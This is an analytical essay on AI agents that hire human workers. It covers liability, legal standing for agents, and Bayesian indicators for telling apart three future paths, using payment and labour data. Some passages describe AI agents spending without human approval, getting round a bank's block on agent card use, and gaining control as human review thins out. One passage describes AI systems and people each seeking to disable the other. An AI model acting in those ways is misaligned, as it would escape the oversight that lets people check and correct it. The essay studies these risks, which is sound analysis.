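Krook would make users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and expects courts to develop a duty for workers to be careful when they take orders from an agent. That seems fair to someone who agrees to pass a huge sum through their own bank account, but unfair to someone who photographs a door for $25, because even a careful worker sees only one errand. The operator and the website can see all the errands, so giving them a duty to check would do more good.

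Another of Krook's ideas does put the burden on the user. Britain's Animals Act of 1971 makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper is not at fault. A similar law could treat the user as the keeper of an agent with a record of misbehaviour. It would help less when an agent with no such record caused harm.

### An owner for every agent, or legal standing for agents

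Krook describes a proposal to group all of a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would go beyond registering each agent to an owner. The A-corp could sign contracts and spend money, and a court could fine it or make it bankrupt. Workers could file claims for unpaid wages against the A-corp, even if the agent that hired them had since copied itself or disappeared.

Workers might still not get their money. If an A-corp owes twelve stewards $200 each and has $300 left, each of them gets $25. Requiring the A-corp to deposit wages before the shift would solve that problem, but the deposit wouldn't cover a large injury claim. Like any register of agents, this one would also work only if websites and payment companies turned away unregistered agents.

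A company behind an agent might also have no people in it. JURIST describes a 1986 thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a company replaces its workers and then its managers with machines, then buys back all its own shares. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this. The stewards could sue such a company, but nobody would be left to feel ashamed of how it treated them, or to go to prison. A rule that required a named person as well as a company would be harder to evade.

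Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving advanced AI systems legal standing, so that they could make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they compare this with the rights that companies and states already have. Their main aim is to prevent violent conflict between people and AI systems whose goals differ. They describe the default as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

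For example, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and a fight is worth 1. If one side attacks while the other stays peaceful, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets nothing. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose enforceable contracts let the two sides trade, which raises the value of peace from 3 to 5 for each. A side that stays peaceful now gets 5, compared with 4 for attacking, as long as the other side stays peaceful too. Attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace but doesn't remove the need for trust.

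Giving AI agents legal standing would matter most to workers hired by self-funding agents, because those workers could sue the agent itself. The agent could also sue a builder who didn't turn up.

Krook thinks legal personhood for agents is impractical, mainly because punishment would not work. If a court banned one copy of an agent, the user could start another. If it banned the whole model, it would also punish the copies that had done nothing wrong. This objection is strong for crimes but weaker for unpaid wages, because the worker needs money rather than a punishment. Even then, the agent could move its money to a copy before the worker collects it. Personhood could also shield the people behind an agent from liability. Air Canada could not shift the blame to its chatbot, but a similar company might succeed if the law treated the agent as a separate entity.

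The peace argument also weakens as computing gets cheaper. If a steward works for $6 an hour, an agent saves $20 by hiring the steward for the five-hour task when a computing-hour is worth $50. When a computing-hour is worth $2, hiring the steward saves nothing, so the agent loses little by ending the trade. People would then need to have something else the agents wanted, such as land, electricity or the computers themselves.

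For the jobs on offer in late 2026, a named owner protects workers better than legal standing for the agent would, because almost every agent that hires people has an owner and existing law already covers owners. Legal standing would help mainly with agents that really have no owner, and only if those agents keep enough property to pay what they owe.

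## Which observations would tell the paths apart

Almost every agent that hired people in 2026 had an owner whom a worker could sue. If agents without owners became common, that would be evidence for uncontrolled agent markets, because it is much more likely on that path than on the other two. Many of the figures that companies publish about agents do not help tell the paths apart, because they would look much the same on all three.

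### How an observation changes the odds

Suppose that by 2030 one of the three paths will dominate the business of organising trade fairs, and that someone with no opinion gives each path a chance of one third. After an observation, Bayes' theorem gives the new chance of each path:

P(path | observation) = P(observation | path) / (the sum of that probability over all three paths)

The probabilities below are illustrations, not estimates. The last column lists the paths in the same order as the columns before it.

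| Observation | Probability if teams last | Probability in uncontrolled markets | Probability under AI-directed labour | Chance of each path afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A site where agents hire people reaches a million sign-ups | 60% | 65% | 75% | 30%, 32.5%, 37.5% |
| The number of agents in use doubles in a year | 90% | 95% | 95% | 32%, 34%, 34% |
| Agents commit more than half of all spending on fairs without a person's approval | 5% | 55% | 60% | 4%, 46%, 50% |

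Sign-ups are weak evidence of which path we are on, because joining a site is free and people do it out of curiosity whether or not there is work. The number of agents is even weaker evidence, since all three paths involve a great many of them. Agents spending money without approval is strong evidence against human–AI teams, because on that path a person makes the important choices.

Only the ratios between the probabilities matter. If the probabilities of a million sign-ups were 6%, 6.5% and 7.5% on the three paths, reaching a million would be surprising, but it would change the odds by the same small amount as before. The third result is fairly robust. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance, rather than 5%, that teams would let agents spend this freely would still lower the probability of the team path from 33% to 15%.

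The absence of an observation is also evidence. The probabilities that unapproved spending stays below half are 95%, 45% and 40% under the three paths. If it does stay below half, the chance of the team path rises to 53%.

High unapproved spending does not separate uncontrolled markets from AI-directed labour, but the share of unapproved orders that payment companies cannot trace can. Suppose they cannot find out who runs the agents behind half of these orders, and that this has a probability of 5% on the teams path, 60% on the uncontrolled markets path and 10% on the AI-directed labour path. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities and dividing each product by their sum gives uncontrolled markets 84%, AI-directed labour 15% and teams less than 1%. The multiplication is valid only if the two observations are independent on each path. Two news stories based on the same payment company's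 figures count as one observation.

### Spending that nobody approved

Most payment services still ask for the user's approval before paying. Meta's Muse, which reached Britain on 24 November, needs approval before it completes a purchase, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026). TechRadar's *This is possibly the last Black Friday as we know it* describes a British trial in which a customer approved an order for nine small pizzas and the agent then paid straight from the customer's bank account, within limits per payment and per month. Approval is useful because agents often choose badly. Visa had 22 agents make 15 purchases each, and only 57% of the choices suited the user's needs, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026).

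Limits set in advance make approval harder to define. Since August, developers who use Amazon's cloud service have been able to give an agent a budget and an expiry time, and the service checks each payment against the budget before it goes through, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026). A person approves the total but sees none of the payments. The indicator should count a purchase as unapproved if no person saw it before the money moved, even if it was within a limit. Otherwise, a firm could switch from approving every order to approving one yearly budget, and the indicator would stay at zero.

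The share of purchases that nobody approved should also be measured by the money spent. If an agent buys 1,000 pieces of data at five cents each and the organiser approves one $950 invoice, nobody approved 99.9% of the purchases, but these made up only 5% of the spending.

Stripe's figures on agent spending don't separate approved from unapproved purchases, so the best available evidence is indirect. In a Visa survey reported by Chain Store Age, six in ten consumers said they would not let AI spend any amount without approval, but 27% were comfortable with AI spending money on its own without limits. Such answers depend on the wording of the questions. Companies are similarly cautious. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* reports that firms can now give agents their own payment cards, with spending limits and approval rules. It also cites a survey in which 52% of finance chiefs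 would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to how they manage cash, but fewer than one in three would let it move money between budgets.

The days on which companies use AI also help tell the paths apart. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, used records from Ramp, which provides business cards and expense software. If agents worked around the clock without people, Sunday would account for about a seventh of the week's AI use, or 14%. Sunday's share of tokens, the units of text that models process, fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

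This is good evidence against office software that runs itself, but weaker evidence against AI-directed labour, because a super-agent directing stand builders would be busiest when the builders were at work. The share could also fall because ordinary office use grew faster than agent use, even if agents were working every weekend. An agent that uses many tokens may also spend no money.

### Payments that operators make to themselves

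Agents' payments over the x402 protocol look like a better indicator, since anyone can read them on a public blockchain. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, one of the blockchains the protocol uses. It then traces whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's control.

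In 21% of the payments, the payer and the payee were the same wallet, or the money circulated within a closed group of wallets. Ling and colleagues call these payments fictitious. They made up 54% of the total value. Another 64% of the payments went between linked wallets, for example ones that had received their first money from the same source. Some of these may be genuine, because a company that provides wallets for its customers' agents funds them from one account. Only 15% of the payments went to a wallet with no visible link to the payer.

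Genuine trade was therefore worth between $188,000, the amount that certainly reached a service listed in the protocol's main catalogue, and $20.3 million, the amount that Ling and colleagues could not show to be fictitious. The lower figure leaves out unlisted services, and the upper one includes payments between linked wallets that might be honest. Faking payments costs almost nothing, because the network fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each, and the companies that relay them covered the fees.

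A simple scheduled program leaves the same payment record as an agent, so a real payment need not come from an agent. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million in x402 payments made since May 2025. He removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. A loose test counted a payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. A strict test also required this pattern to last for months, and the payer either to appear in a public register of agents or to buy from more than one seller. Agents made 0.6% of the remaining payments by value under the strict test and 7.5% under the loose one, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million in 16 months.

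Hodge estimates that agents spend roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, in line with the strict test. At $24 a day, the running cost in the earlier example of a self-funding agent, that would keep 7 to 15 agents going, compared with the 1,700 suggested by the raw third-quarter total. The strict test may leave out real agents, since one that does a single job and always pays the same seller the same price would fail it. But even the spending that passes the loose test would support only about 170 agents.

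Visa, working with the data firm Artemis, calculated a total of $15.0 million up to April 2026 after removing test payments and trades that people made with themselves. The three studies' totals can differ because they cover different periods and blockchains, and none of them measures how much agents spent.

Faked payments make a high count much weaker evidence for uncontrolled markets. Suppose real demand has a 10% chance of producing a high count if teams last and a 50% chance in uncontrolled markets, so that seeing one favours uncontrolled markets by five to one. Now suppose operators also have an 80% chance of faking a high count on either path, whatever the real demand. The chance of seeing a high count becomes 82% if teams last and 90% in uncontrolled markets, and the ratio falls to about 1.1.

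Counts of agents have the same weakness. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 registered agent identities on 26 blockchains in August 2026. One blockchain held 62% of the identities but only 2% of the register's reviews. On Base, which had about 40,600 identities, only 16,892 buyers made any x402 payment in 30 days. They spent $639,049, or about $38 each. The total includes any payments between linked wallets, so genuine spending was probably lower.

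Purchases on ordinary cards are harder to fake and far larger. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that agents ordered about $20 million of goods through Stripe's wallet, Link, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. *KI-Agenten gehen einkaufen* (2026) compares this with the $48.6 billion that Americans spent online between Thanksgiving and Cyber Monday, a share of 0.04%, though Link handles only part of the market. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents account for 0.4% of online purchases worldwide by number and 0.2% by value.

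Bain's figures imply that an agent's average purchase is half the usual size, but the fraud-prevention firm Forter put the average at $225 over Black Friday, compared with $99 for purchases by people. Each company has data on only part of the market, so a trend within one company's data is more reliable than a comparison between companies. Growth rates can also mislead. Agents' spending through Link rose 95% from the previous Friday to Black Friday, which Stripe called a record. According to figures that Coin Turk cites, all online retail spending in the United States rose from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion between the same two days. As a share of that total, agents' spending through Link fell by more than 40%.

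### Missing office jobs

If AI directs human labour, manual pay should rise for a while compared with office pay. Lasting human–AI teams should keep office pay up, especially for experienced people. It is unclear how uncontrolled agent markets would affect pay.

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than its growth between 2005 and 2019 would suggest, according to a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The researchers think companies are hiring fewer people, not laying them off. In industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

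The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The 1.5 million gap is 4.5% of the expected total, so it would disappear if growth in these jobs had slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year since 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI. The comparison with other jobs is more convincing because it doesn't rely on that assumption. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But the researchers point out that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of this difference, and both could happen on any of the three paths.

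Earlier data give a weaker signal in the same direction. Boesler's *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI* reports that employment in 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI fell 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew 0.8%. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the health sector, the fall was 1.6%.

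The closest study of pay compares occupations by how much they use AI, rather than comparing manual with office work. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found that real wage growth fell 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations that used Anthropic's Claude most, with no detectable effect on employment. The wage effect was largest among the lowest earners and absent among the highest. This pattern would fit a future where AI strengthens experienced staff and makes junior staff cheaper to employ, which could happen with either human–AI teams or AI-directed labour.

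Average pay can also mislead, because it can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose an office has six experienced people on $40 an hour and four juniors on $20, for an average of $32. If the firm stops replacing juniors who leave, the average eventually rises to $40. A useful indicator would therefore compare the pay of people with the same experience in manual and office jobs.

### Nine indicators

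Six of the nine indicators in the table appear to have no regularly published figure, so the table marks them as unmeasured. Gondauri and Batiashvili, two economists who looked for signs of an agent economy in public statistics, note that there are not yet comparable worldwide data on how much work firms delegate to AI or how often people override it.

| Indicator | Human–AI teams | Uncontrolled agent markets | AI-directed labour | Latest reading and publisher | How it misleads |
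|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a person improves results | Yes, for many years | Little effect, since few people check | Only in physical work | A gain of 0.4 percentage points, in one test by Xu and colleagues | Most tests give people no information of their own |
| Agents' spending without approval | Small share | Large share | Large share | Unmeasured | A person may approve without looking |
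| Agent payments, without artificial trades | Growth mainly on cards that users control | Growth between unknown wallets | Growth, including wages | $5,000–11,000 a month over x402, by Hodge's estimate | Operators pay themselves, and simple programs look like agents |
| Price gap between certified and uncertified agents | Small, since a person checks the work | Too small to pay for safety | Large, since super-agents rely on certificates | Unmeasured | Certified suppliers may also offer better service |
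| Insurers' terms | Cheaper cover if a person approves | Exclusions, or no cover | Cover for a named owner, including injured workers | Unmeasured | Early prices reflect insurers' lack of data |
| Incidents with no traceable operator | Few | Many | Few | Unmeasured | Better reporting looks like more incidents |
| Agents that cover their own costs | Rare | Common | Possible but unnecessary | Unmeasured, apart from single anecdotes | The operator may pay hidden costs |
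| Repeat hiring of people by agents | Rare | Mostly single errands | Common | Unmeasured | A person may be giving the orders |
| Manual pay compared with office pay | Little change | No clear prediction | Rises, then falls | 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | It counts jobs, and AI is only one possible cause |

### Measuring what nobody measures

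Payment companies could measure unapproved spending by recording whether a person saw each purchase before payment. Wallets that ask for a face scan already have this information, but company cards would need to record it for purchases within a spending limit.

No widely trusted body certifies agents yet, so the price gap between certified and uncertified agents can't be measured directly. Until one does, published safety tests such as Gray Swan's tracker could stand in for a certificate. A marketplace could show the test results to a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare what the two groups pay. The gap is meaningful only relative to the extra cost of supplying a safe agent, which is $60 in the ticket example. A gap of $30 would mean that buyers care about safety, but unsafe suppliers would still earn $30 more on every sale.

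Insurance quotes could show how much a person's approval is worth. Each quarter, somebody could ask brokers to quote for the same job with and without approval, such as an AI agent selling tickets that could cause $6,000 of damage. If cover costs $60 when the agent acts alone and $20 when a person approves each sale, insurers believe that approval prevents about two thirds of the losses, ignoring the insurers' own costs. If both quotes are $60, they believe it prevents none. Insurers have more reason than companies that sell agents to estimate this correctly, because they pay for their mistakes.

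To measure untraceable incidents, a regulator could take 100 reported cases at random and give investigators a month to find each agent's operator. If they failed in 30, the true share would probably lie between 22% and 40%, a range narrow enough to detect a doubling. Shops cannot do this on their own yet. Visa Acceptance Solutions (2026) found that only 23% of merchants can tell AI-driven visits from human ones, and Hodge notes that declaring an agent's owner in the public registers is voluntary and most participants don't.

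An agent that covers its own costs should be able to prove it with its accounts. It would need its own wallet, a record of every expense, and several months without money from its operator. The tracing method that Ling and colleagues used would then show whether its income came from independent customers or indirectly from the operator.

Repeat hiring is the simplest of these to measure, because hiring sites have the records. RentAHuman could publish the share of workers that the same agent hires again within three months, separately for jobs that a person chose and jobs that an agent chose. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace in June where agents hire other agents and build up lasting reputations, according to *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026). It could provide similar figures, though they would not measure demand for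 people.

### How one path turns into another

An observation that identifies the right path one year can also mislead the next, because one path can turn into another. Human–AI teams can become an uncontrolled market when reviewers have too much to check. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours a day to check 80 orders, or six minutes each, and catches 90% of the bad ones. If 5% of the orders are bad, an average of 0.4 bad orders get through each day. If the agents then produce 240 orders a day, the reviewer has two minutes for each and catches only half of the bad ones. With 5% still bad, an average of six get through each day, 15 times as many, although output has only tripled.

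Suppose reviewers used to send back nearly all of a careless supplier's bad orders and now let half of them pass. The supplier loses less by being careless, and cheaper agents start to win business, though the records still show that a person approved every order. Firms could detect the change by timing the reviews or by planting a few bad orders and counting how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's Economic Index, which rates how much people let Claude decide for itself, gives an early hint of the same change.

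People can also approve fewer and broader decisions until an AI system is in charge. An organiser might approve each of 60 purchases for a fair, then only the six largest, and finally just a total budget of $12,000. The agent spends the same amount in each case. None of these steps looks like giving an AI control of the fair, and the organiser may be pleased with each one.

Abuse can push a market towards rules that require a person's approval, and banks have moved first. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with a card number that a customer has given them, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*. Agents can therefore avoid the block by using the more permissive banks. Stripe gets its agents' purchases through on single-use virtual cards, although merchants complain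 that these cost more to accept. If one serious fraud led all the banks to adopt JPMorgan's rule, unapproved spending would fall quickly, but this would not be evidence that people improve the results, because the rule would have caused the fall.

Agents could stop hiring people once robots become cheaper, but this would happen at different times in different trades. A $30,000 robot that works for 5,000 hours costs $6 an hour, before repairs and electricity. If it only puts up stands at one fair for 20 hours a year, it works 100 hours in five years and costs $300 an hour. Warehouses would therefore stop hiring people long before small fairs did, unless companies rented out robots by the day. A fall in hiring by agents could then mean either that AI managers had failed or that they had switched to robots. Researchers could tell which by checking whether agents still run the warehouses.

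### The strongest evidence against each path

The strongest evidence against lasting teams could come from a fair trial that gave people their usual advantages. Organisers, for example, could visit the hall, phone the exhibitors and use what they already know. If agents working alone did as well in several trades, after counting the people's wages, the main reason to expect lasting teams would be gone, though laws might still keep people in place. Existing tests mostly gave people no such advantages.

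The best evidence against the uncontrolled-markets path would be safe agents that kept their share of an open market for several years, at prices that covered the extra cost of safety. The market would have to admit agents without proof of who ran them, because good results in a market where a card network checks agents would only show that the checks work. The lack of a large disaster so far is weak evidence, because most firms still keep their agents from dealing with strangers. Prices would not reflect harm to people who are not customers, so the evidence would also have to show that the share of incidents with a traceable operator had not fallen.

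If AI agents hire few people in 2026, that is only weak evidence against AI-directed labour, because few agents can run a project and even fewer have money to spend. Stronger evidence would be agents that can run projects and have money but still rarely hire the same person twice. That could happen because people refuse the work, robots do it, or owners prefer human managers.
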